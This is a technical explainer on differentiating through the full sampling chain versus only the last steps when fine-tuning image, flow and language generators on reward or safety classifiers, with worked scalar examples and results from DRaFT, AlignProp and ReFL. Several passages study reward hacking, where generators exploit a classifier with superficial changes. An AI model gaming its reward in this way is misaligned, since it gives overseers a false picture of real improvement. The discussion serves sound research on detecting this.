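# Full-trajectory and truncated gradients for shaping the behavior of iterative generators

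## What is being differentiated, and where the gradient can be cut

An iterative generator is a model that builds its output over many steps, each taking the previous step's result as its input. Most current image, video and text generators work this way. Image models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX start from random noise and refine it in about 20 to 50 passes through the same neural network. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

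Developers usually change what such a model produces by fine-tuning it, which means scoring its outputs and adjusting its weights to raise the scores. The score, called the reward, often comes from a classifier or a model of human preferences. A safety loss is a reward with the sign reversed. The reward comes only once, at the end, while the weights act at every step. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a credit assignment problem, because a fault in the finished image may stem from an early step or a late one.

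Suppose a text-to-image model receives the prompt "a woman on a beach at sunset" and returns a nude picture. A classifier gives the picture a 0.9 probability of containing nudity, and the developer sets the reward to minus that probability. The model took 50 steps to make the picture. Fine-tuning methods differ mainly in how many of those steps the training signal reaches and how it reaches them.

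### One step of each generator

By convention the steps count down from the starting noise $x_T$ to the finished output $x_0$. Early steps are the noisy ones near $x_T$, and late steps come just before $x_0$.

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a corrupted image, and sampling removes that noise little by little. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write one step in a form that covers the common samplers:

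$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + c_t\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise, and the sampler's schedule fixes the coefficients $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$. The network also takes the prompt as input, which the notation omits.

A flow model predicts a velocity, the direction in which an image drifts as noise increases, and the sampler moves the other way. This is an Euler step, the simplest way to follow a curve numerically:

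$$x_{t-1} = x_t - h_t\,v_\theta(x_t, t)$$

The step size $h_t$ is the difference between two neighboring noise levels. After the starting noise, nothing random enters.

For an autoregressive language model, $x_t$ is the text so far, with $t$ tokens still to come. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the sampler draws one, and appending it to the text gives $x_{t-1}$. A small change in the weights shifts the probabilities smoothly, but the drawn token either stays the same or changes to another.

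All of these fit the pattern $x_{t-1} = f_t(x_t, \theta)$, with any random draw treated as a fixed extra input. In diffusion and flow models, $f_t$ is differentiable, and its Jacobian matrix $J_t = \partial f_t / \partial x_t$ gives how a small change in the step's input changes its output. A sequence of sampled tokens has no such matrix. *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the essential difference between flow models and language models for fine-tuning.

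### The gradient as a sum over steps

The same weights act in all $T$ steps, so a change in $\theta$ affects the output in $T$ places at once. For a single step the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dx_{t-1}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial \theta} + J_t\,\frac{dx_t}{d\theta}$$

Substituting this equation into itself, from the finished output back to the starting noise, gives the full-trajectory gradient:

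$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla r(x_0)\; J_1 J_2 \cdots J_{t-1}\; \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial \theta}$$

Each term is easiest to read from right to left. The factor $\partial f_t/\partial\theta$ is the direct effect of step $t$, meaning how far a change in the weights would move that step's result if its input stayed fixed. The Jacobians carry this change through the remaining steps to the finished image, and $\nabla r(x_0)$ converts the resulting change in the image into a change in the score. The term for the last step, $t=1$, has no Jacobians, while the term for the first of the 50 steps in the beach picture has 49. That first step matters for the content because, as Liang and colleagues note, early steps largely determine an image's layout.

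In a flow model $J_t = I - h_t\,\partial v_\theta/\partial x_t$, and in a diffusion model $J_t = a_t I + b_t\,\partial\epsilon_\theta/\partial x_t$. Both have an identity term, which passes the image along up to a scale factor, and a term that contains the network's derivative. The network term causes most of the difficulty with the exact gradient. An appendix to *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) lists the practical objections to that gradient: it requires keeping the intermediate values of every step in memory, the product of Jacobians can vanish or explode, and each training update has to run the whole sampler.

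### Places to intervene

A stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$, cuts the gradient by treating a value as a constant when taking derivatives, without changing the value itself. For example, at $x=3$, $x \cdot \mathrm{sg}(x)$ equals 9, like $x^2$, but its derivative is 3 instead of 6. A stop-gradient therefore changes the update but not the generated image.

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) use the whole sum in their basic method, DRaFT. Their variant DRaFT-K places a stop-gradient on the state $x_K$, which removes the terms from all earlier steps. The resulting truncated gradient contains only the terms for $t = 1$ to $K$.

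Wu and colleagues instead put the stop-gradient on the input to the network at every step. This removes the network part of each Jacobian and leaves only the scalar $a_t$, which is 1 in a flow model. Early steps still have their own terms in the gradient, but it no longer includes how a change at one step affects what the network does at the next. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) arrived at nearly the same cut. They wrote out the exact gradient, substituted the identity matrix for the factor that couples the steps, and set the remaining scale factors to 1.

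Liang and colleagues allow a partial cut by feeding the network $\alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sg}(x_t)$, which has the same value as $x_t$ but multiplies the network part of the Jacobian by $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes that part, $\alpha = 1$ leaves it unchanged, and any value in between scales it down.

A two-step example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the "image" is a single number $x$, the velocity is $\theta x$, and the sampler takes two Euler steps of size 0.5 from $x_2 = 1$. Then $x_0 = (1-\theta/2)^2$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is the sum of $-0.5\,x_1$ from the last step, $-0.5\,x_2$ from the first step, and $+0.25\,\theta\,x_2$ from the first step's effect passing through the network in the last step. Liang and colleagues call this third term the nested gradient.

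| Choice | Parts kept | Derivative at θ = 1 | Derivative at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | all three | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Last step only (K = 1) | −0.5 x₁ | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Stop-gradient on network inputs | −0.5 x₁ − 0.5 x₂ | −0.75 | −0.25 |

At $\theta=1$ the three choices give gradients in the same direction that differ only in size, which a different learning rate would correct. At $\theta=3$ the stop-gradient on network inputs gives the wrong sign, so an update meant to raise $x_0$ would lower it. The toy example proves only that this can happen, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does in an image model with billions of weights.

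### Backpropagation through time

These techniques come from training recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence by updating an internal state at each position. Clark and colleagues compare their computation to the standard training method, backpropagation through time, which unrolls the network so that every time step becomes a layer and then applies the chain rule through all the layers. The full computation was impractical for long sequences, so practitioners cut the backward pass after a fixed number of steps. *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) traces the full method to work by Werbos in 1990 and the truncated version to Williams and Zipser in 1995.

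Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, point out that truncation systematically removes long-range effects from the gradient, so averaging over more data does not recover them. The estimate is biased toward a weight's short-term effects, and the usual guarantee that gradient descent converges no longer holds.

Tallec and Ollivier demonstrate the problem with a row of 23 agents, each of which passes half of its state to its left-hand neighbor at every time step. One parameter sends a positive signal to the 10 agents on the left and a negative signal to the 13 on the right, and the goal is to bring the leftmost agent to a target value. Raising the parameter helps at first but does more harm later. Truncated backpropagation diverged when cut after 10 or 100 steps, although a signal needs only 23 steps to cross the row, and converged when cut after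 200. The shorter truncations gave a gradient with the wrong sign, so a smaller learning rate would not have helped. Their remedy was to cut at random points and scale up the surviving terms so that the gradient estimate is correct on average. It converged in all five runs. The remedy made only a small difference on real text, where a character-level language model reached a test error of 1.40 bits per character with it and 1.43 without it.

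Image generators differ from recurrent networks in a way that makes truncation look worse. A recurrent network usually has a loss at every time step, so each step still has a nearby loss to learn from after a cut. A generator has only one reward, at the end. With $K=1$, 49 of the 50 steps behind the beach picture contribute nothing to the update. Those steps still change, because they use the same weights, but the gradient omits the effect of those changes. If an adjustment lowered the nudity score through the late steps but raised it by more through the early ones, the truncated gradient would point the wrong way, as it did for the row of agents.

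*Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* shows that the bias from truncation is bounded if the gradients shrink quickly with distance. There is little reason to expect this in image diffusion, where Clark and colleagues found that gradients grow as $K$ increases. However, a biased gradient with little noise can still train a model better than an exact one that varies widely from sample to sample.

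### Leaving the reward undifferentiated

All the cuts so far modify the pathwise derivative, which follows a sample's path from the weights to the reward with the random noise held fixed. The other main option is the policy gradient, which statisticians call the score-function estimator. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, treat the two as distinct strategies for the same task, estimating how an average changes with the parameters of a distribution. For a chain of sampled steps, the policy gradient is

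$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) \Big]$$

where $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$ is the probability (or probability density) of the step that the sampler took. Neither a Jacobian nor a derivative of $r$ appears. In the beach example, the developer would generate a batch of pictures from the prompt, score them, and subtract the average score. The update then makes the steps behind the above-average pictures more probable and those behind the below-average ones less so.

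*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) compares the policy gradient with the pathwise derivative. The policy gradient needs only the values of the reward, so it works when the samples are discrete or when the reward is discontinuous, such as a human verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". But its variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions, and an image has thousands. The pathwise derivative usually has lower variance, except where the function is rough, and a long chain of network calls can be very rough.

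A policy gradient needs randomness in the steps, which the plain Euler step lacks. Liang and colleagues report that policy-gradient methods for flow models therefore first convert the sampler into an equivalent random one. The pathwise route needs a differentiable reward. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer without one has to train a differentiable substitute first, which requires extra data and introduces error. The paper also describes reward-weighted training, which avoids both requirements by running ordinary supervised training on generated samples and giving more weight to those with high rewards.

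For text, the choice narrows to approximations or the policy gradient, because no pathwise estimator for common discrete variables can be exact for every differentiable function, as He and Wu (2026) prove in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*.

### What a safety objective looks like

The simplest safety objective is a classifier or detector score on each finished image, as in the beach example. In a harmless version of this, Clark and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf object detector on pictures of a farmers' market, searched for "a person" and "people", and trained the generator to lower the detection scores. Before training, most of the pictures had people in the background. Afterwards, they contained only vegetables.

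Other goals, like gender balance in portraits of doctors, apply to a set of images rather than to each image alone. Shen and colleagues specify a target distribution, such as equal numbers of men and women. For each batch, they work out which images would have to change to match that distribution and assign every image a target class accordingly. Each image then has its own loss, and the gradient formula applies as before.

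Developers can also use concept erasure, which fine-tunes a generator to stop producing a given kind of content. This method often sets targets for the network's predictions at individual steps and needs no score for the finished image.

### Robust and superficial change

Suppose that the fine-tuning succeeds and the nudity score for the beach prompt falls from 0.9 to 0.05. The number alone does not show that the model has stopped producing nude pictures. A change is robust if it persists under the following tests, and superficial if it does not:

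- New prompts. The rate of unsafe images stays low for paraphrases, other settings and other styles that the training never used.
- Other evaluators. A separately trained classifier, and people looking at the pictures, agree that the content is gone.
- Attacks. Someone who deliberately searches for inputs that bring the content back does not find them.
- Later fine-tuning. The rate stays low after further training of the weights on unrelated, harmless data.

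A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so any claim of robustness should name the test.

Fine-tuning against a classifier can easily produce superficial changes that other evaluators expose. Clark and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned a generator so that an image classifier would label its pictures of mice as cats. The pictures acquired cat-like textures, but the animals mostly kept their shapes. Shen and colleagues got a similar result unintentionally when they fine-tuned the denoising network to balance gender. The classifier labeled some faces as one gender while people saw them as the other. A more exact gradient does not prevent this. If the beach classifier responds mainly to skin texture, following the exact gradient of its score is an efficient way to alter skin texture.

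Choosing a second evaluator also takes care. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of training on one preference model, HPSv2.1, and reporting scores from others, including PickScore, as "out-of-domain" results. But Wu and colleagues note that HPSv2.1 and PickScore are both versions of the image-and-text model CLIP, fine-tuned on different data. Two evaluators built from the same model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a classifier and a human viewer.

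## Differentiating through the whole sampling chain

The most direct way to train an iterative generator on a reward is to compute the full gradient sum, so the developer does not have to guess which steps matter.

Robotics researchers had already trained small diffusion models this way when two groups applied the idea to Stable Diffusion in 2023. Clark and colleagues used a method called DRaFT, and Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used one called AlignProp, described in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*.

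### One training update

For the beach prompt, a single update has four stages:

1. Sampling. The model starts from random noise $x_T$ and runs all 50 steps, while the software records how each number came from earlier ones. Both groups used DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise after the start.
2. Scoring. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, so a decoder first turns $x_0$ into pixels. The nudity classifier then scores the picture.
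3. The backward pass. The software computes how the score would change with each pixel, carries this back through the decoder, and then goes through the sampling steps from the last to the first.
4. The update. An optimizer uses the accumulated gradient to adjust a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights.

The third stage needs only one running vector $g$, which holds the derivative of the score with respect to the current latent:

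$$g_0 = \nabla r(x_0), \qquad g_t = g_{t-1} J_t, \qquad \nabla_\theta\, r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{t-1}\,\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial \theta}$$

At each step the software adds one term to the sum and multiplies $g$ by that step's Jacobian, without ever building the Jacobian. In Stable Diffusion, the latent for a 512 by 512 image has 16,384 numbers, so the full matrix would have about 268 million entries. The product $g_{t-1}J_t$ has only 16,384, and one backward pass through the network computes it directly.

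### Fitting the chain into memory

The backward pass needs the network's intermediate values, or activations, from every step. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion takes about 20 GB of GPU memory with a batch of one image, so they estimate that a chain of 50 steps would take about 1 TB. That estimate is probably somewhat high, since all 50 steps share one copy of the weights and optimizer state, but even half that amount would be far too much for a single GPU.

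LoRA, the first way to reduce memory, freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that a layer computes $Wx + BAx$ instead of $Wx$. The product $BA$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. In AlignProp, LoRA cut the trainable weights from 800 million to 800,000 and the memory to about 500 GB. Most of the activations must still be stored, because the gradient has to pass through the frozen layers to reach earlier steps.

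Gradient checkpointing reduces the memory needed for activations. During sampling, the software stores only the input latent to each step. During the backward pass, it reruns the network from that latent to recompute the step's activations, uses them, and discards them before moving on. The stored latents for all 50 steps take up about 3 MB. Checkpointing cut AlignProp's memory use from 512 GB to 15 GB but required an extra run of the network for every step. *DIA* (2025), a paper on adversarial attacks against diffusion models, uses the same step-by-step decomposition to compute a gradient along a whole trajectory without storing the full chain's activations.

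Later papers still give memory as a main reason to avoid the full chain. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes the exact gradient as unbiased but too memory-intensive to use at scale, and Wang and colleagues make the same objection for current image models. The objection is strong for a chain without checkpointing, but with a checkpoint at every step, the full chain holds the activations of only one step at a time, as a method that differentiates a single step also must. Computing time and the quality of the gradient are therefore better reasons to avoid the full chain.

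Researchers have moved away from differentiating the whole chain, so most of what they know about the exact gradient in image generation comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Wang and colleagues compare their methods with four earlier ones on SD3.5 and two FLUX models, but none of the four differentiates the whole chain.

### Why the gradient explodes or vanishes

A chain with a single number in place of the image shows the problem. Let every step multiply its input by a constant $a$ and add the weight $\theta$, so that $x_{t-1} = a\,x_t + \theta$. Each step's Jacobian is then $a$, and the direct effect of $\theta$ at each step is 1. Over 50 steps the derivative is

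$$\frac{dx_0}{d\theta} = 1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{49} = \frac{a^{50}-1}{a-1}$$

| | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term for the first step | 0.006 | 1 | 107 |
| Full derivative | 9.95 | 50 | 1,164 |
| Share from the ten earliest steps | 1% | 20% | 62% |
| Last step only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum with the Jacobians removed | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Raising or lowering the factor $a$ by 10% determines whether the gradient comes mostly from the early steps or barely depends on them. Neither shortcut in the last two rows reflects this difference, because both give the same answer for every value of $a$.

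The derivative of 1,164 is correct, since raising $\theta$ by 0.001 moves $x_0$ by 1.16. A developer could compensate with a smaller learning rate in this chain, but that works poorly in a real network, where the factor differs from picture to picture and a few pictures can dominate a batch's gradient. With one picture at $a = 1.1$ and three at $a = 0.9$, the first would supply more than 97% of the summed gradient. The image also depends nonlinearly on the weights, so a very steep slope may hold only for a tiny change in them.

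Training can make the factor worse. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026), a paper on control policies, points out that direct backpropagation uses the Jacobians of the model being trained. Badly behaved derivatives in that model compound over the denoising chain and can destabilize the optimization. In the scalar chain, an update that moved $a$ from 1 to 1.1 would make the next derivative 23 times larger.

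In image models, another likely source of growth is classifier-free guidance, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the sampler runs the network with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. Clark and colleagues used a guidance weight of 7.5, so each Jacobian includes the difference between two network derivatives, multiplied by 7.5.

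### What happened with Stable Diffusion

In Clark and colleagues' experiments, the gradient grew and changed direction as they differentiated through more steps. Once the backward pass covered more than 30 steps, the gradient was almost at right angles to the gradient from the last step alone. This would be expected if the terms from earlier steps swamped the last one, as they do in the scalar chain at $a = 1.1$.

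They then tested gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit without changing its direction. They tried limits from 0.001 to 1,000 while training on the preference model PickScore. When they differentiated through the full chain, the tightest limit improved training substantially and the loosest impeded it. When they differentiated only the last step, the limit made almost no difference. Clipping did not close the gap between the two methods. It can prevent one huge gradient from disrupting the weights, but doesn't change how much each step contributes to the gradient's direction.

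In a separate experiment, Clark and colleagues trained on another preference model, HPSv2, for 10,000 updates. Differentiating through the full chain raised the average score on the test prompts from 0.270 to 0.303, while differentiating through only the last step raised it to 0.347.

Prabhudesai and colleagues had a different problem with the full chain. Their model collapsed within two epochs (passes through the training data) and produced the same image regardless of the prompt. They attribute this to over-optimizing the reward, so they chose the length of the backward pass at random for each update.

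### Instability and reward hacking

These two results point to different failures. The full chain gave a lower score on HPSv2, the measure Clark and colleagues were training on. If the exact gradient had simply been a faster way to exploit HPSv2, that score should have been higher, perhaps with worse pictures. Together with the growing gradients and the effect of clipping, the lower score is good evidence of numerical instability.

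AlignProp's collapse is harder to interpret because generating the same image for every prompt can maximize a reward that ignores the prompt. The aesthetic score that Prabhudesai and colleagues used in some experiments ignores the prompt. They warn that optimizing it too far makes images stop matching their prompts, and they ended those runs at the seventh epoch. The nudity classifier also ignores the prompt, so a picture of empty sand would get a perfect score every time.

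However, a few oversized updates could also have damaged the model. AlignProp's learning rate of 0.001 was 2.5 to 5 times the rates that Clark and colleagues used. Prabhudesai and colleagues describe the images the model produced after it collapsed, but its reward score would be more informative. A high score would suggest that the model had exploited the reward, whereas a low score would suggest that optimization had failed.

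Each failure can also occur without the other. A short backward pass does not prevent reward hacking. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' comparison, ReFL, which differentiates a single step, over-optimized by the 14th update. Clark and colleagues' truncated variants also ended up producing very similar high-scoring images. The researchers tried to prevent this by randomly disabling parts of the aesthetic classifier during training, but variety still collapsed when they disabled 95% of them. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) notes that, without regularization, generators that need only one or a few steps can also learn to produce unrealistic images that get high scores.

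Training can be unstable even without a flawed preference model. In *Reparameterization Flow Policy Optimization*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with a reward that came mainly from the physics simulator. Differentiating the full generation process made training unstable. Each update sharply changed the distribution of actions, and the model became worse at reproducing actions it had taken one iteration earlier.

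A developer can look for signs of instability and reward hacking during training by tracking the gradient's size, the training reward and a second evaluator's score. Erratic rewards alongside spikes in the gradient suggest instability, and clipping, a lower learning rate or a shorter chain may help. A reward that rises smoothly while the second evaluator's score falls suggests reward hacking, which a more stable gradient would only speed up. Clark and colleagues compared three ways to limit reward hacking: stopping early, penalizing distance from the original model, and multiplying the finished adapter by a constant below 1. Scaling the adapter worked best when they trained on HPSv2 and tested on PickScore.

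Both failures matter for safety training. For example, Shen and colleagues had to abandon the exact gradient when they trained a model to balance gender in portraits.

### Where the full chain still runs

Since 2025, the clearest successes with the full chain have come from control policies, networks that choose a robot's next action from its current state. A flow policy generates an action from noise in a few Euler steps, much as a flow model generates an image. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) lists gradients through the sampling process among the main ways to improve such policies during use.

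Backpropagating through the whole chain can be unstable even when the chain is short. *SAC Flow* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used four sampling steps and trained the policy on a learned estimate of future reward. With an ordinary velocity network, the gradient grew sharply as it passed back from the last step to the first, and the policy performed poorly.

Their remedy was to redesign the network. One version adds a gate $q$ between 0 and 1, which the network also learns, and replaces the usual Euler step with

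$$A_{\text{next}} = A + h\,q\,(\hat v(A) - A)$$

Here $A$ is the unfinished action, $h$ is the step size and $\hat v$ is the value the network proposes. If the gate stays fixed, the step's Jacobian is a weighted average of the identity and the derivative of $\hat v$. This keeps the step's contribution to the gradient closer to a factor of 1 when the network's derivative is large. A second version uses a Transformer with normalized layers. Both versions kept the gradient's size nearly constant across the chain, and training worked with 4, 7 and 10 steps. Most of these experiments trained policies from scratch or from demonstrations, although Zhang and colleagues also describe an adapter version for existing policies. It is still unknown whether the same change would stabilize a 50-step image model.

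Zhong and colleagues instead kept an ordinary flow policy and added a penalty, the usual flow-matching loss computed on the policy's own recent actions. This penalty preserves the paths from noise to those actions while the reward gradient changes the weights. A second loss encourages the policy to explore. On a task with a soft-bodied jumping robot, the method reached an average reward of 3,024, compared with 1,598 for the best alternative. Removing the penalty lowered performance on all three tasks where they tested this.

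Their gradient covers every step that generates an action and also passes through the simulator. They still cut it between short segments of the robot's movement, because gradients can also explode over long simulations.

Results with longer chains are mixed. DrAC, a diffusion policy in the same comparison, differentiates through all 20 of its denoising steps. It had the best average on two of the seven tasks but reached only 84 on the jumping task. The methods differ in too many other ways to attribute that failure to chain length. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) instead trains a separate one-step policy on the reward, because its authors consider backpropagation through the flow compute-intensive and unstable.

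Few-step image generators are the other natural setting for full-trajectory gradients. Developers make them by distillation, which trains a fast model to imitate a slower one. *Reinforcing Few-Step Diffusion Models via Shadow Posterior Matching* (2026) lists several methods that train such generators by backpropagating a differentiable reward, including DI++, DMDR and DIDR. If the factor per step stayed the same, the shorter chain would solve most of the problem. Over four steps, the scalar derivative is 4.6 at $a = 1.1$ and 3.4 at $a = 0.9$. But each step of a fast model covers more of the sampling process. A four-step chain would need a factor of about 3.3 per step to amplify a change in the starting noise as much as the 50-step chain does at $a = 1.1$.

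Some developers of few-step models therefore avoid differentiating through the chain of steps. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) adds noise to the model's own samples, differentiates through a single prediction from each noised sample, and keeps the distillation loss as a regularizer.

Differentiating through the full chain takes more memory for video generators. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) differentiates only the last four steps. Its peak memory rose from 56 GB with one step to 75 GB with four. If memory kept growing at that rate, a 50-step chain would need about 370 GB. Checkpointing could reduce this, but it would require running a large video network again at every step.

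Some quantities can be optimized only with a gradient through the full chain. The starting noise affects the picture only through all the steps, so a truncated gradient with respect to it is zero. DOODL, a 2023 method that Clark and colleagues reproduced, adjusts the noise for each picture rather than the model's weights. With 20 adjustments, generation took about 60 times as long as normal. Clark and colleagues also used the full gradient to learn a separate guidance weight for every sampling step, but this brought little improvement at large scale.

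## Differentiating only the last steps

Truncation avoids the growing gradients of the full chain and saves most of the backward computation, but it drops the gradient terms from the earlier steps. Four methods from 2023 truncate in different ways.

### Four late-step methods

Like the full-chain method, DRaFT-K scores the finished picture, but it backpropagates through only the last $K$ steps. Clark and colleagues got the best trade-off between reward and computation with $K=1$, where each update runs 50 steps forward and one backward. At that setting, the activations fit in memory without gradient checkpointing.

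DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") also differentiates a single step but uses each picture several times. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished picture, as much as a picture normally contains before its last step, and removes it again:

$$x_1' = \alpha_1\,\mathrm{sg}(x_0) + \sigma_1\,\epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_1' - \sigma_1\,\epsilon_\theta(x_1', 1)}{\alpha_1}$$

The noise schedule fixes $\alpha_1$ and $\sigma_1$, the amounts of image and noise in the mixture. The classifier scores $\hat{x}_0$, the gradient passes through this one denoising step, and the software sums the gradients from several copies. Using two copies per picture made training about twice as efficient as plain $K=1$, with only about 10% more computation. Clark and colleagues also tried reusing the reward's gradient from the original picture instead of rescoring each copy, but training became unstable. They suspect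 that this gradient differs between a picture and its copies, even though they look nearly the same. If so, a gradient from a single picture is very noisy, which would explain why averaging helps so much.

ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning), a slightly older method, scores an estimate of the finished picture instead of running the sampler to the end. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a one-step estimate of the finished picture at each step of a 40-step sampler. Their preference model gave every estimate a low score during the first 15 steps, but after step 30 it could generally tell good generations from bad ones. ReFL therefore runs the sampler to a random point in the last ten steps, estimates the finished picture in one step, scores the estimate, and differentiates only that one step. It alternates these updates with ordinary training on captioned images, which limits overfitting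 to the reward. *OneReward* (2025), a paper on mask-guided image generation, still describes the procedure this way and calls it scalable.

Like DRaFT-K, AlignProp scores the finished picture, but it draws a new $K$ between 0 and 50 for every update, so some updates cover almost the whole chain.

| Method | What the reward model scores | Steps in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-K | Finished picture | The last K, with K fixed |
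| DRaFT-LV | Finished picture and re-noised copies | The last one, once per copy |
| ReFL | One-step estimate from a late step | The step that makes the estimate |
| AlignProp | Finished picture | The last K, with K random |

If ReFL always jumped from the last step, it would be identical to DRaFT-K with $K=1$.

### What the missing terms can do

Suppose that the image is a single number, that the reward is that number, and that the sampler takes two steps:

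$$x_1 = x_2 + 2\theta, \qquad x_0 = x_1 - \theta$$

Substituting gives $x_0 = x_2 + \theta$, so the full derivative is $+1$. With $K=1$, the stop-gradient treats $x_1$ as a constant, and the derivative is $-1$. A developer who uses this truncated derivative to raise the output by 0.1 would lower $\theta$ by 0.1. The output would instead fall by 0.1, because the first step adds 0.2 less and the last step makes up only 0.1 of that.

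The gradient does not explode in this example, so the error comes from truncation alone. The averaging in DRaFT-LV would not correct it, because the averaged gradient still omits the first step's contribution.

Prabhudesai and colleagues took AlignProp's random cut points from Tallec and Ollivier, but AlignProp's formula leaves out the compensation factors, which scale up the surviving terms to remove the bias. In the two-step example, let $K$ be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The last step's term, $-1$, survives with probability 2/3 and needs a factor of 1.5, while the first step's term, $+2$, survives with probability 1/3 and needs a factor of 3.

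| K | Derivative without compensation | Derivative with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | +1 | +4.5 |
| Average | 0 | +1 |

Without compensation, the updates cancel out and the model learns nothing on average. With 50 steps, AlignProp includes the last step's term in almost every update, a middle step's term in about half of them, and the first step's term in about one in 50. Its gradient is better understood as giving less weight to earlier steps than as unbiased.

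That weighting may be useful. In the scalar chain from the previous section, with a factor of 1.1 per step, it lowers the average derivative from 1,164 to about 241. Fully compensating for it would restore the average to 1,164, but would multiply the first step's term by about 50 in the rare updates that include it, making those updates enormous.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-order Informed Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model*, prove that truncation biases the gradient, which they call a structural bias. If the reward and the sampling steps are differentiable almost everywhere and have bounded gradients, the full gradient is correct on average, and the truncated gradient is off by the average of the terms it omits. This holds for every $K$ below the full length, but the result does not show how large the omitted terms are or whether they point in the opposite direction to the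 truncated gradient. Both depend on the model, the reward and the stage of training.

A penalty on distance from the original model, one of the safeguards against reward hacking, can add to the imbalance. *Reward Score Matching* writes the gradient of DRaFT-K step by step with such a penalty included. In the last $K$ steps, the reward and the penalty act in opposite directions. In all earlier steps the reward term is zero, so only the penalty remains, and it pushes the model back toward its original behavior.

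### Small K won on Stable Diffusion 1.4

In a 2023 experiment, Clark and colleagues found that differentiating only the last step beat differentiating the full chain on HPSv2. They also tested three values of $K$ between these two settings, with 16 pictures per update.

| Steps differentiated | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2695 |
| 1 | 0.3467 |
| 5 | 0.3500 |
| 10 | 0.3431 |
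| 30 | 0.3116 |
| 50 (full chain) | 0.3033 |

DRaFT-LV scored highest, at 0.3536, and ReFL reached 0.3427. Five steps did slightly better than one, so the result favors a short backward pass more than the last step alone. In a similar test on the aesthetic score, performance also got worse once $K$ passed 10.

The comparison holds the number of updates constant, so it understates the advantage of small $K$ in computing time. But it may also understate how well the full chain can perform. Clark and colleagues list one set of training settings for all their variants, and tight gradient clipping helped the full chain much more than it helped $K=1$. A learning rate and clipping limit chosen for $K=50$ might have narrowed the gap.

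Clark and colleagues also tried deterministic policy gradient, which trains a second network to predict the final reward from an intermediate state and follows that network's gradient at every step. Although they describe it as optimizing the whole sampling process without bias, in their setup it did worse than the truncated variants, in part because its predictions were poor at the noisiest steps. It did better than differentiating through the full chain.

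The improvement from $K=1$ carried over well to new prompts. A model trained on prompts from a different dataset, Pick-a-Pic, kept about 83% of the HPSv2 gain on the same test prompts. The improvement carried over less well between evaluators, even closely related ones. Training on PickScore instead of HPSv2 produced only 23% of the HPSv2 gain.

### How late-step training changes early steps

Even when the gradient covers only the last step, fine-tuning also affects the earlier steps. Clark and colleagues tested this by switching the LoRA adapter on for only part of the chain. The original model generated the first part of each picture, and the adapted model took over for the last 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 steps. With only a few adapted steps, the pictures barely changed. The adapter had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to make a substantial difference, although the gradient had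 covered only the end of the chain. They also tried using the adapter at the start and switching it off later, and found that the early steps contributed to the improvement.

The cause is that a LoRA adapter adds the same matrices to the network at every step. The network receives the step number as an input, so its response can vary, but an adjustment that makes colors richer at the last step will probably have some similar effect at the 20th. These small changes accumulate. If each of 50 steps shifts the picture by the same amount in the same direction, and later steps pass the shift on unchanged, the total is 50 times what the last step contributes. The truncated gradient then has the right direction but is one fiftieth the size of the full-trajectory gradient. The optimizers in these experiments, Adam and its variant AdamW, largely compensate for the difference in size because they rescale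 the update to each weight.

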